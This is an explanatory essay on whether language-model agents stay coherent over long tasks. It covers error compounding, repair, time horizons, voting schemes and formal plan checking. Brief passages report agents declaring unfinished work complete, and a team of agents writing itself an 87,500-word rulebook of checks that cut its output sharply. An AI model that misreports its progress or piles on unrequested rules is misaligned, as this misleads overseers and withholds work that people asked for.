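# Are language models coherent enough over many steps to be deployed as agents? The claim and the evidence

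## What the claim says and what would make it true

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text and then writes replies to the text it is given. A chatbot shows the reply to a person and waits for the next message. An AI agent runs the same kind of model in a loop. The model picks an action, such as searching a database or sending a payment, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks again until the task ends. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and do research, jobs that take many actions that depend on one another.

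Developers and many users claim that language models now plan, classify, summarise and stay coherent well enough to work as agents. Others disagree, either because they think the models lack one of these abilities or because they think the abilities fail when a program combines them in sequence. Much of the disagreement comes from the words "well enough", because the standard depends on the task. A model that can draft refunds for a clerk to approve may be far from able to run the refund department.

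### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that her kettle arrived cracked and she wants her money back. The shop's agent has tools for searching orders, reading the refund policy, sending messages and paying refunds. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies these tools along with instructions, memory and checks. It combines the shop's instructions, the tool descriptions and the customer's message into one text and passes it to the model. The model replies with a request to search for orders under her email address. The harness runs the search, which finds a kettle for $60 and a set of pans, and adds the result to the text. This completes one step. The model then receives the whole text again, including the new result, and produces its next request.

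The agent then opens the kettle order, which was delivered twelve days ago, and reads the refund policy. The policy covers damaged goods within 30 days if the customer sends a photograph, and refunds go to the card used for the purchase. The agent asks for a photograph, gets one, and calls the refund tool, which times out. If the agent assumes the refund failed and calls the tool again, it may refund $120 for a $60 kettle. If it looks up the order first, it finds that the payment went through, tells the customer and closes the ticket.

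A run is the complete attempt, from her message to the closed ticket. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* (2025) describes a run as a loop that continues until it meets an exit condition, such as a final answer, an error or a maximum number of turns.

Planning means choosing a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to the goal under given constraints. Here the agent has to put the date check and the photograph before the payment. Execution means carrying out a plan correctly, even if someone else wrote it. An agent with a perfect plan can still make a mistake in execution, such as refunding the pans.

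Classification means assigning something to one of several categories, and an agent handling the refund does it repeatedly. It has to decide whether the request is for a refund, an exchange or a complaint. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide from the company that makes the Claude models, describes a similar case, in which a model sorts refund requests from technical questions and sends each to its own process. The agent also classifies when it picks a tool and when it judges whether the task is finished. That last judgement is harder than it sounds. "The hardest skill for an agent is stopping", according to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an essay on a long-running project in which several agents work side by side.

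Summarisation means shortening a text while keeping what later work needs. The agent summarises when it leaves a note on the ticket for the next clerk. In long runs the harness may also replace the earlier history with a summary to save room, which engineers call compaction. If the summary omits that a refund was already sent, the agent may pay it again.

An agent is coherent if it keeps its goals, constraints, facts and earlier decisions consistent over the run while adapting to new evidence. If it promised a customer a refund to her card at the fourth step, it should not offer her store credit at the ninth unless something has changed. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists mostly failures of this kind for long tasks. Agents lose track of an earlier decision, declare a half-finished job complete, or drift from the goal.

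Automated planning, a branch of computer science much older than language models, has an exact standard for whether a plan is valid. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard. A task has a starting state s₀, a set of goal states G, and a rule γ that fixes which actions are possible in each state and which state each one leads to. A plan is a list of actions a₁, …, a_T, and each action produces a new state, sₜ = γ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ). The plan is valid if every action is possible in the state where it occurs and the last state, s_T, belongs to G.

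Both conditions matter. Under the shop's policy, the agent can pay only after the photograph arrives. An agent that pays first and asks for the photograph afterwards still ends with a satisfied customer and a closed ticket, so the task would be counted as a success. For this reason, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues do not accept completion rates, the verdicts of other language models or the plausibility of the agent's own explanations as proof that an agent can plan. They also separate actions that inspect the world, such as searching the orders, from actions that change it, such as paying, because repeating a payment costs $60 while repeating a search wastes only a second or so.

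### Words that people use for different things

"Agent" has no settled meaning. Simon Willison, in *Building effective agents*, a note on Anthropic's guide of the same title, complained that most people who use the word assume everyone else shares their definition. Anthropic usefully distinguishes workflows, in which programmers fix the order of operations in advance and call the model at set points, from agents, in which the model directs the process. A shop could handle refunds with a workflow that uses one model call to sort the message and another to draft the reply. Such a system would need little planning or coherence, so its success would be weak evidence about agents in the stricter sense, which is the sense that matters for the claim.

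The word "long" is also used in three senses. A task may be long because it takes many dependent steps. A model may have a long context window, meaning it can process a lot of text at one time. A system may have long-term memory, so that facts from Monday's session are available on Friday. Chen and colleagues found that researchers routinely confuse these, though any one can occur without the others. A question about a 500-page contract needs a large context window but perhaps only one step. A refund that takes forty steps can fit in a small window if the harness keeps discarding what the agent no longer needs, though it may also discard something the agent does need. A shopping assistant that remembers a customer's shoe size has memory between sessions but may never face a task of more than three steps.

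The steps must also depend on one another. A thousand separate refunds are not a long task in this sense, because a mistake in one does not affect the next.

The distinction matters because people often wrongly infer that a bigger context window makes an agent more coherent. Agents may also fail to use the information they have stored. Asterisk describes agents that wrote onboarding guides and lessons-learned documents, failed to return to them, and later rediscovered the same lessons, even after they could search the project's history.

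### The argument in four premises

With the terms in place, the case for deploying agents looks like this:

1. Components: language models have each ability the task needs, such as planning, classifying, summarising and using tools.
2. Chaining: these abilities hold up when each step builds on the results of earlier ones.
3. Repair: the agent, or something around it, notices errors and corrects them before they do harm.
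4. Acceptable failure: the failures that remain are rare enough, and mild enough, for the use in question.

Most demonstrations test only the first premise. Sorting 99 of 100 customer messages correctly shows that a model can classify, but not that it will recover at the seventh step from a wrong label at the second. The best-known theoretical objection, that small errors multiply over many steps, applies to the chaining premise, and its force depends on how often repair works.

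Unlike the other premises, the fourth can't be settled by testing the agent, because it depends on the job. Let q be the share of runs that leave an unrepaired error, L the average loss from such an error if nobody catches it, c the cost of having a person check a run, and d the share of these errors that the person catches. The expected cost per run is qL without a check and c + (1 − d)qL with one, so checking lowers that cost only when c is less than dqL.

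In a made-up example, 2% of the shop's runs go wrong, a wrong refund costs $60, and a clerk catches nine errors in ten. Checking a refund then saves $1.08 on average, but it costs $1.25 if the clerk earns $25 an hour and takes three minutes, so the shop should let the agent issue these refunds unchecked. With the same agent and error rate, checking a refund for a $5,000 camera saves $90 on average, which is clearly worth the clerk's time.

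L depends on how easily an error can be reversed. If the shop can recover a double payment for a $5 fee, L falls to about $5. If the agent deletes the only copy of the customer records, L may exceed the value of the whole shop. An average can hide such rare disasters, which is a reason to treat actions that risk them separately, whatever the result of the calculation. The time needed for checking varies just as widely. Automated tests can check many properties of a program in seconds, while an expert may need as long to check a market study as to write one.

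OpenAI and Anthropic apply the same reasoning in their guides. OpenAI advises companies to rate each tool by whether it can change anything, whether the change is reversible and how much money is at stake. It also advises them to send risky actions, such as large refunds, to a person "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". Anthropic recommends customer support and programming as early uses, partly because success there is easy to measure.

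So "good enough" splits into three claims of very different strength. Under supervised use, a person reviews the work or can correct it before it takes effect. The person does much of the correcting, so the agent only has to make the work cheaper or better after the cost of review. Under unattended bounded use, nobody reviews the work, but the task is well specified and has a clear test of success. An example is issuing refunds under $100, with a written policy and a program that compares each payment with the order. The hardest case is unattended open-ended use, such as "Cut our refund costs without annoying good customers," where the agent must also find out what the job requires and nobody can easily tell whether it succeeded. Evidence for the supervised claim does not by itself support the open-ended one.

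### Who has made the claim

Anthropic's 2024 guide nearly states the premises. It said agents were appearing in real use as models matured in "engaging in reasoning and planning, using tools reliably, and recovering from errors". It also warned of compounding errors, recommended extensive testing in isolated environments, and told readers to use something simpler wherever it would do. In 2025 OpenAI described a broader role for agents, defining them as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". It named refund approval among the decisions that suit them, because it calls for judgement that fixed rules handle badly. Both companies sell these models, but their practical advice supported the supervised claim and a cautious form of the bounded one.

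Users' views have shifted further. The change can be followed in the work of Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes the newsletter *One Useful Thing* and has written about each generation of models as it came out. In November 2025, he wrote that Google's Gemini 3 "still needs a manager who can guide and check it" (reposted in Willison, 2025). By June 2026, he was describing a nine-hour autonomous run on complex software projects, and he wrote in his newsletter post *The twilight of the chatbots* that long-running, self-correcting systems "do not need constant human intervention". In September, he wrote in *The Overhang* that the newest models could "reliably do weeks worth of human work when properly guided and harnessed" (Mollick, 2026).

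The last five words of that sentence matter a lot. He chose the projects himself, knew the subjects well enough to see where the models went wrong, and asked for second versions. The evidence strongly supports supervised use and the value of a good harness, but it doesn't show what happens without someone guiding the models.

Programmers date the change a little earlier. Willison, a programmer, told a conference in September 2026 that coding agents had become "reliable enough to use on a day-to-day basis" in November 2025, according to ClawBeat's *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (2026), a machine-written summary of the talk. He credited new models combined with harnesses built for programming.

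In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) made the boldest and most carefully qualified of these statements. He called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He asked it to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take twenty minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas, chose a service that would alert equipment sellers to public projects before bidding opened, and read the agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. The plan would have impressed Mollick if it had come from a team of MBA students. He stopped the experiment before the agent could run the business because he worried that it would take customers' money and give them poor value. He concluded that AI "likely" cannot yet run a business consistently on its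 own.

He found no major factual errors in another project, a website about a literature course, but the first version was joyless and the second childish. Each fix took minutes, yet the model "did not notice any of these problems itself". This is a failure of repair, and fact-checking would not catch it.

The same weakness appeared on a larger scale when Mollick told a team of agents to stop building new 3D worlds and polish the ones they had. The agents wrote themselves a rulebook that reached 87,500 words in twelve days, and new releases fell from hundreds a day to about a dozen. 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese report on the episode, says the agents could add a check for every fault but could not judge whether the checks together still served the original task. Mollick accepted some of the blame for giving a vague instruction, but open-ended work consists of vague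 instructions.

### Who has denied it

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, worked on automated planning for decades before language models arrived. He and his colleagues argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) that the models "cannot plan themselves but can play a variety of constructive roles". They proposed having a language model suggest plans and a separate program, with guarantees of correctness, accept or reject them.

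He suspected that models recalled plans instead of working them out. In Communications of the ACM, he compared them to job candidates who have rehearsed the interview questions, so a good answer about why manhole covers are round reveals nothing about their reasoning. One way to test for this is to rename the objects and actions in a puzzle without changing its logic. Early models' plans often looked plausible but failed formal checks, and the models did even worse after the renaming.

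Kambhampati's denial is narrower than his title suggests. He objects to the model alone, whereas companies deploy a model inside a harness, which can include the kind of verifier he wants. For example, a shop can write a few lines of ordinary code to block any refund without a photograph. His objection therefore has most force where nobody can write the verifier, which is often the case in open-ended work.

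He has since adjusted his position without giving it up. According to the summary of an April 2026 podcast interview, *Reasoning Models and Planning*, he explains that the developers of newer "reasoning" models, which produce long intermediate text before they answer, moved the verifier into training. Roughly, a program checks the model's attempts during training, and the developers reinforce the ones that pass. He still asks whether the result is reasoning or a refined kind of retrieval, and how far it carries over to unfamiliar problems. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) objects to calling the intermediate text "thinking" because the word implies a resemblance to the steps a person would take. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the underlying science as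 "far from settled". A shop owner can measure how many refunds a model gets right without knowing whether it is reasoning, though knowing would help predict how it would handle a refund unlike any it has encountered before.

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that models which produce text one piece at a time accumulate errors, and that an agent cannot plan without an internal model that predicts the consequences of its actions. He thinks training on text will not provide such a model. In late 2025 he left Meta to found a company devoted to these "world models".

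Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, changed his mind about agents, at least for programming. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that agents did not yet work as colleagues, that they lacked continual learning among other things, and that fixing this would take about a decade. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents had basically not worked before December and basically worked since. Programming is the field where tests make work easiest to check, so his reversal is much stronger evidence for bounded use of agents than for open-ended use.

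Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, object mainly to the evidence. Kapoor and colleagues observed that simple baselines often beat complicated agents when an evaluation counts cost as well as accuracy, a point that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues take up in their own tests. Work from Narayanan and Kapoor's group in early 2026 also found that reliability had improved much less than capability. This is compatible with nearly everything Mollick reports, because an agent can sometimes produce astonishing work and still be a poor choice for a job where nobody will check for its failures.

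Older denials of the claim deserve less weight now, though the discount should not be the same for all of them. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classed 44% as expired, meaning that a fifth or less of the original effect remained, and another 34% as weakened. The expired findings were mostly failures of capability, such as losing facts in the middle of a long text and abandoning a correct answer when challenged. Either failure would once have been a good reason not to let an agent handle refunds. Models still had difficulty with instructions spread over several turns of a conversation, but less than before.

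## Theory: how errors add up over many steps

The simplest argument against long runs assumes that an agent gets each step right with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that a single wrong step ruins the task. The agent's chance of getting all n steps right is then pⁿ. If p is 99%, that chance is 90% for a ten-step task, such as processing a refund, and 37% for a 100-step task. To have a 50% chance of completing a 1,000-step task, the agent needs a p of about 99.93%.

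The same formula gives some grounds for optimism. If the error rate e = 1 − p is small, the agent has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 0.69/e steps. That is 69 steps if it errs on 1% of them and 693 if it errs on 0.1%. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% accuracy would be hard to notice on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent take on tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. This may partly explain why coding agents seemed to start working so suddenly.

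LeCun popularized a version of the argument about tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model produces one at a time. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he argues that every token carries some risk of leaving the set of reasonable answers, so the chance of staying inside it falls exponentially with each token. He concedes that independence between the errors is "a very strong assumption". He thinks training can lower the risk for the questions most people ask, but not for the enormous number of rarer ones.

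The formula overpredicts failure when applied to tokens. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that a model with a 1% error rate per token would have only an even chance of producing a fully correct text of about 70 tokens, or roughly 50 words. Models now write working programs many times that length, so either the error rate per token is tiny or most errors do no lasting harm. Counting steps makes more sense for agents, since a step has a result that someone can check.

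### What the formula assumes

Miranda lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and nothing repairs them. None of these assumptions holds for real agents, but dropping them doesn't always improve the agent's predicted performance.

For a given average success rate per step, a perfect run is always less likely when some steps are harder than others. If 98 steps of a 100-step task always succeed and the other two succeed half the time, the average success rate is 99%, but only 25% of runs are perfect, compared with 37% when all the steps are equally hard. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports a severe case in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which a player swaps two blocks of coloured pieces by sliding and jumping them. On the larger puzzles, OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves but failed more than half the time on a few.

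Unevenness between runs has the opposite effect. If half of an agent's runs contain no errors and the other half go wrong on 2% of steps, the average error rate is again 1%, but 57% of 100-step runs contain no errors, because more of the errors fall in runs that have already failed. A shop's agent might handle ordinary orders flawlessly but make many errors on any order with two currencies. The shop would do better with that agent than with one that spread the same number of errors evenly.

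The error rate may also depend on the length of the task. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of short calculations in which each result feeds into the next. Every 24-step chain was the first half of a 48-step chain, with identical numbers. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when another 24 followed. A second small model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps of a 96-step chain than on a 48-step chain. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the drop for Qwen3-8B and about half of it for gpt-oss-20b.

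These were small models doing arithmetic without tools, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current agents. But the effect means an engineer can't safely measure p on short tasks and raise it to the nth power. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) similarly concludes from 27 papers on agents and language models that competence at the parts of a task does not reliably lead to success on the whole task.

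### Adding repair

The assumption that nothing repairs errors matters most. If the agent or its harness repairs a share r of errors before they do harm, the chance of success over n steps becomes (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% and nine errors in ten repaired, 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and the agent completes 90% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%. In the kettle example, looking up the order after the refund tool timed out was a repair of this kind.

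The success rate still falls exponentially with the number of steps, and for the same agent it is back down to 37% at 1,000 steps. Repairing errors at a fixed rate lets the agent do tasks ten times as long in this example, but it doesn't remove the limit on their length.

In practice repair takes time, and an error can do damage before it is fixed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore uses a model with three states: clean, contaminated and failed. At each step a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q, and a contaminated run either recovers with probability r or fails permanently with probability b. With the paper's illustrative values of q = 3% and b = 5%, the chance that a run has not failed after 100 steps works out at about 11% if the agent never recovers, 31% if r is 5%, and 76% if r is 45%. The agent makes errors at the same rate in all three cases, so the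 difference comes entirely from how quickly it recovers.

In the forum thread *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, an early critic of LeCun pointed out that a model which reasons in writing can write a wrong answer and then correct it, so the probability of error can fall as well as rise. Another participant defended a stronger version of LeCun's argument. Models learn by imitating text, and as their output gets longer, it drifts away from anything in the training data, so they have few examples of how to recover. If this version is right, grammar should stay correct indefinitely, because the internet is full of small slips followed by correct sentences, and models should struggle most where people do their thinking in private.

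It also suggests that agents need examples of recovery, and there is some evidence for this. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), which studies agents that operate several computer applications in one workflow, reports that extra training on successful runs raised a model's success rate from 9.2% to 13.8%, but the share of failed states it could recover from stayed at 0.35%. After training on recovery, a fairly small model became better than Kimi K3 at rescuing Kimi K3's failed runs, although K3 did far better on ordinary tasks.

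### Do agents repair their errors?

An agent may succeed often because it makes few errors, so a high success rate does not show that it repairs them. Miranda proposes plotting success rate against task length and checking whether a formula that allows for recovery fits the curve better than pⁿ does. A better fit would suggest that the agent repairs errors but would not prove it, because quite different processes can produce the same curve.

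A better test would be to add a false note to the refund ticket, saying that the customer has already been refunded, and see whether the agent checks the payment record before it refuses the refund. The tester would record the state of the work at fixed points, since a run that went wrong and recovered can look the same at the end as one that never went wrong. Comparing these runs with otherwise identical runs without the false note would show how much of the damage the agent undid.

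Studies of naturally occurring errors suggest that agents often fail to recover from them. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined 1,122 runs that contained at least one mistake. In 69.5% of them the agent never recovered to solve the task, and in 38.5% it never flagged the error while reasoning. In the simple formula above, with an error rate of 1% per step, repairing 30% of errors would raise the success rate over 100 steps from 37% to only about 50%.

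*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* reports an even lower recovery rate for the strongest models. With no hint that something was wrong, they recovered from 22 to 24% of failed states and from none of their planning errors. But these states come from failed runs, so they leave out mistakes that an agent noticed and fixed along the way. The share of all errors that agents repair is therefore probably higher. GPT 5.5 completed 85% of the same workflows from a clean start, which would be hard to explain if it made many errors and left most of them unfixed.

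*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, compared failed runs of an early GPT-4 model and a later one. The earlier model tended to repeat actions that had failed, while the later one was much better at adapting to its mistakes. Both still had trouble in environments without clear feedback, where mistakes are hardest to correct.

An early error that the agent doesn't notice may instead make later ones more likely. *Locating Hidden Failures* found that in software engineering, 40.4% of steps were wrong when the previous step was wrong, compared with 3.0% when it was right. For agents operating a computer, the figures were 58.1% and 5.3%. Reasoning and planning accounted for 46% of first mistakes and 35% of all mistakes, while faulty actions accounted for 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. For example, an agent that misreads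 the policy at the second step may take a series of wrong actions as a result.

The 40.4% doesn't prove that errors cause more errors, since a hard stretch of work would also produce several in a row. Experiments that insert errors into a model's history better distinguish these explanations. Clustering makes no difference under pⁿ, because the first error already ruins the run, but it matters once repair is possible, since an agent that builds on a mistake has more to undo. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) found that agents that chose one step at a time rarely recovered from an early wrong turn, while agents that looked several steps ahead recovered no matter when the first error occurred.

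### The half-life of an agent

Steps are an awkward unit because one agent may open and edit a file in a single step while another takes five. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord instead measured tasks by how long they take a person. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. In survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last, this chance is called the hazard.

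If T is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time, its success rate on a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/T).

T, the 50% horizon, works like the half-life of a radioactive element. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The probability of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/T), so the agent succeeds with probability s on tasks of length t = T · log₂(1/s). This length is 0.32 T for 80% success and about 0.0145 T for 99%. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours should therefore manage 80% on tasks of a little over three hours, but 99% only on tasks of under nine minutes.

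Ord's proposed mechanism is again pⁿ. A long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. He took the fit to METR's data as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. Human success in the same data fell more slowly than a constant hazard predicts. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on twelve-hour tasks, where the half-life formula gives 6%. People may be better at fixing their mistakes, or the figures may mix people of different ability.

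Under Ord's formula, the 50% horizon should be about three times as long as the 80% horizon, but METR found it to be four to six times as long. Later analyses used a Weibull curve, S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^κ), in which a shape κ below 1 means that the hazard falls as the task goes on. According to Zhao, Hamilton estimated κ to be between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. In 2026, Ord also concluded that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate".

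For a given 50% horizon, a falling hazard makes the agent better at very long tasks and worse at short ones, which is bad for anyone who needs high reliability. The table compares the two curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Falling hazard (κ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 15 hours | 20 hours |
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 13 minutes | 1 hour 31 minutes |
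| 99% | 8.7 minutes | 31 seconds |

A company that wants to leave an agent unattended should not work out the agent's 99% horizon from its 50% horizon, because the result depends heavily on the curve assumed and there is little data at high success rates.

The average hazard can also fall without agents becoming steadier as they work. Suppose the hazard is constant within each task, but the half-life is one hour for half of the tasks and nine hours for the rest. Agents would then succeed on 71% of one-hour tasks and 25% of nine-hour tasks, whereas a single constant hazard fitted to the first figure would give 5% for the second. The average hazard falls because nearly all the successes at nine hours come from the easier kind of task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao proved more generally that curves like METR's cannot rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

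Repeating the same task several times shows whether failures come from particular tasks or occur at random. Zhao applied this idea to METR's runs and found no evidence that the hazard falls within tasks, and some evidence that it doesn't for a few leading models. This analysis assumes that the early part of a long task is as hard as a short task, which was not true in the arithmetic experiment. Chen and colleagues say it is an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

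### Splitting the task and taking votes

If errors multiply over steps, one remedy is to correct them at every step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* with a system called MAKER. It gives each step to a separate model call and samples answers until one leads every other by k votes.

Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always the same wrong one, which is the worst case for voting. The right answer then wins with probability

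1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Requiring a lead of k votes raises the odds of a correct answer to the kth power. A model that is right 99% of the time at each step has odds of 99 to 1. With a lead of three votes, the odds become 970,299 to 1, which gives about a 36% chance of completing a million steps without an error. With a lead of four, the odds are 96 million to 1, and the chance rises to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even very long tasks need few extra votes per step.

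Meyerson and colleagues tested this voting method on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead. The system also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the error rate rose from about one in 1,000 to about one in ten once answers passed 700 tokens. It completed every move correctly, although one step needed 18 rounds of votes.

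This shows that a model with a noticeable error rate can complete a very long chain of steps. But several properties of the task made this easier. The prompt supplied the winning strategy, so the model never had to plan. Each call needed only that strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, which fits in a few lines. Two correct answers always matched exactly, so ordinary software could count the votes. And no action was taken until the vote was over. A shop could take votes on whether to pay a refund, but repeating the payment itself would lose money.

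Splitting the task into small steps also matters. If each call handled a hundred moves, two answers would count as the same vote only if they agreed on all hundred. The expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

Above all, voting works only if the model's most likely answer is the right one. For a step that the model gets right 40% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of success to 23%. Pushkin and Abbé tested o4-mini on Checkers Jumping with twelve pieces a side, which takes 168 moves. It completed none of its runs when steps were isolated, and 16% when voting was added. They left out MAKER's filter for suspicious answers, but doubted that it would catch errors the model makes consistently.

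They call the underlying problem a "no-recovery bottleneck". If each call receives only the current position, later calls cannot detect an earlier mistake. This isolation keeps past errors from misleading the model, but also prevents it from correcting them. Their remedy is to have the model predict eight moves ahead wherever the votes disagree, so that a bad move may lead to a contradiction, and to pool predictions that start from neighbouring positions. This raised success to 56%. Different models also tended to fail on different moves, so combining votes from several models might work better than taking many votes from one.

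Debate between models differs from counting independent votes. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) derives conditions under which checks between agents drive errors close to zero, but its basic theory excludes debate, where messages can be persuasive and wrong.

The theory is encouraging for unattended, bounded use, because a company with a written procedure can often divide it into small decisions and check each one. A goal like "Cut our refund costs without annoying good customers" doesn't come with a list of steps. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution from insight, which is finding the strategy, and they tested only execution at scale. In a preliminary version, agents also voted on how to divide up a problem, but the problem was multiplying large numbers.

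### The argument from computational complexity

Another theoretical objection doesn't depend on error rates at all. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue that some tasks need more computation than a language model can perform, so that no agent built on one can do them reliably. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A language model performs roughly N²·d operations on an input of N tokens, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The amount depends on the length of the input and not on how hard the question is.
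2. Some tasks need more operations than this.
3. Nothing can correctly complete a task in fewer operations than the task requires.
4. So a model given such a task will answer wrongly, or correctly only by accident.
5. Agents use language models both to act and to check, so they have the same limit, and one agent cannot in general verify another's work.

As evidence that the amount of computation is fixed for a given input length, they measured a small Llama model, which performed about 109 billion operations on any input of 17 tokens, whether the text was a request to explain renewable energy or an algebra problem. Their examples of harder tasks include listing every string of a given length, multiplying large matrices, and confirming that a salesman's route through 20 cities is the shortest. Checking every route would mean comparing about 10¹⁷. The rest of the argument relies on the time-hierarchy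 theorem of 1965, which proves that some problems can be solved with more time but not with less.

The theorem is sound, but the argument wrongly extends it from a single pass of the model to an agent. The amount of computation is fixed for each token, so a model that writes ten times as many tokens does at least ten times as much work. LeCun also says in his interview that computation is proportional to the number of tokens produced. An agent's loop adds more passes, so the limit on each pass doesn't cap the agent's total computation.

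Sikka and Sikka anticipate part of this reply. They doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, because each basic operation is the same as before and the budget of reasoning tokens is far too small for many complex tasks. The first reason doesn't answer the reply, because reasoning models perform more operations. The budget is a constraint, but companies can raise it, so it doesn't set a fixed limit on what agents can do. As support, they cite the collapse of reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi. Four months later, MAKER solved the 20-disk version by making more model calls. Sikka and Sikka also accept that several models working together can do more than one model alone.

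Tools weaken the argument further. An agent that has to multiply two matrices can write a short program to do it, and the N²·d limit doesn't apply to the processor that runs the program. Pushkin and Abbé note that models which failed to write out the moves of a long puzzle could write a Python function that produced them all. A program can also find the shortest 20-city route using the Held–Karp algorithm from 1962, which takes around 400 million operations, a few seconds' work for a laptop.

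Most checking also doesn't require proof that an answer is the best possible. An agent only has to add up the distances to confirm that a delivery route is under 500 kilometres. When exact answers do take exponential time, people and ordinary computers have the same limitation, and businesses settle for good approximations.

A narrower version of the argument holds. If an agent immediately answers "yes" when asked whether a staff schedule is optimal, without running a program or working through the alternatives, it cannot have done the computation the answer requires. The harness should make the agent call a solver and show the result.

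## Tests of planning with plans that can be checked

Researchers in automated planning have built solvers of this kind for decades, along with programs that check every step of a plan. These tools also let them grade a language model's plans without anyone judging whether a plan looks sensible.

### How a program checks a plan

Planning researchers usually write problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. A domain file lists the relations that can hold between objects and the actions that can change them. A task file names the objects and gives the initial state and the goal. A state is a set of facts, such as "the truck is in Paris". Each action a has preconditions pre(a), which must hold before it, a set of facts it makes true, add(a), and a set it makes false, del(a). The action is possible in state s if s contains everything in pre(a), and it then leads to

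γ(s, a) = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

which is s without the deleted facts and with the added ones. For the shop's refunds, "photograph received" would be a precondition of paying, and "refund paid" would be an effect.

The most common test puzzle is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand moves one block at a time. Suppose block C sits on block A, block B stands alone on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. A block is clear if nothing sits on it. This plan works:

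| Action | What must hold first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack C from A | C is on A and clear, hand is empty | Hand holds C, A is clear |
| Put C down | Hand holds C | All three blocks on the table |
| Pick up B | B is on the table and clear, hand is empty | Hand holds B |
| Stack B on C | Hand holds B, C is clear | B is on C |
| Pick up A | A is on the table and clear, hand is empty | Hand holds A |
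| Stack A on B | Hand holds A, B is clear | A is on B, B is on C |

A validator, such as the widely used program VAL, works down the list in the same way, updating the facts after each action. It would reject any plan that began by picking up A, because C is on top of it.

A solver that tackles one half of the goal at a time gets stuck on this puzzle, which textbooks call the Sussman anomaly. Stacking B on C first takes only two moves, but it leaves A at the bottom of the tower. Moving C aside and putting A on B traps B under A. To solve the puzzle, the solver has to know what each action does and also account for how the two halves of the goal interact.

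### Renaming the blocks

*PlanBench* (2022), a set of tests from Kambhampati's group, applies the renaming test to puzzles such as Blocksworld, which appears in many textbooks and web pages. In the renamed versions, misleading words or random strings replace the original names, so "unstack" might become "feast". A classical planner does equally well on both versions because it treats names as arbitrary labels. But in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), the best of three early language models found a shortest plan for only 8 of 600 problems with misleading names.

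However, a lower score after renaming doesn't prove recall, because names carry useful information. A person would also find it harder to "feast" blocks than to unstack them. The test is more informative when a model passes, because the model can't have relied on the meanings of the words.

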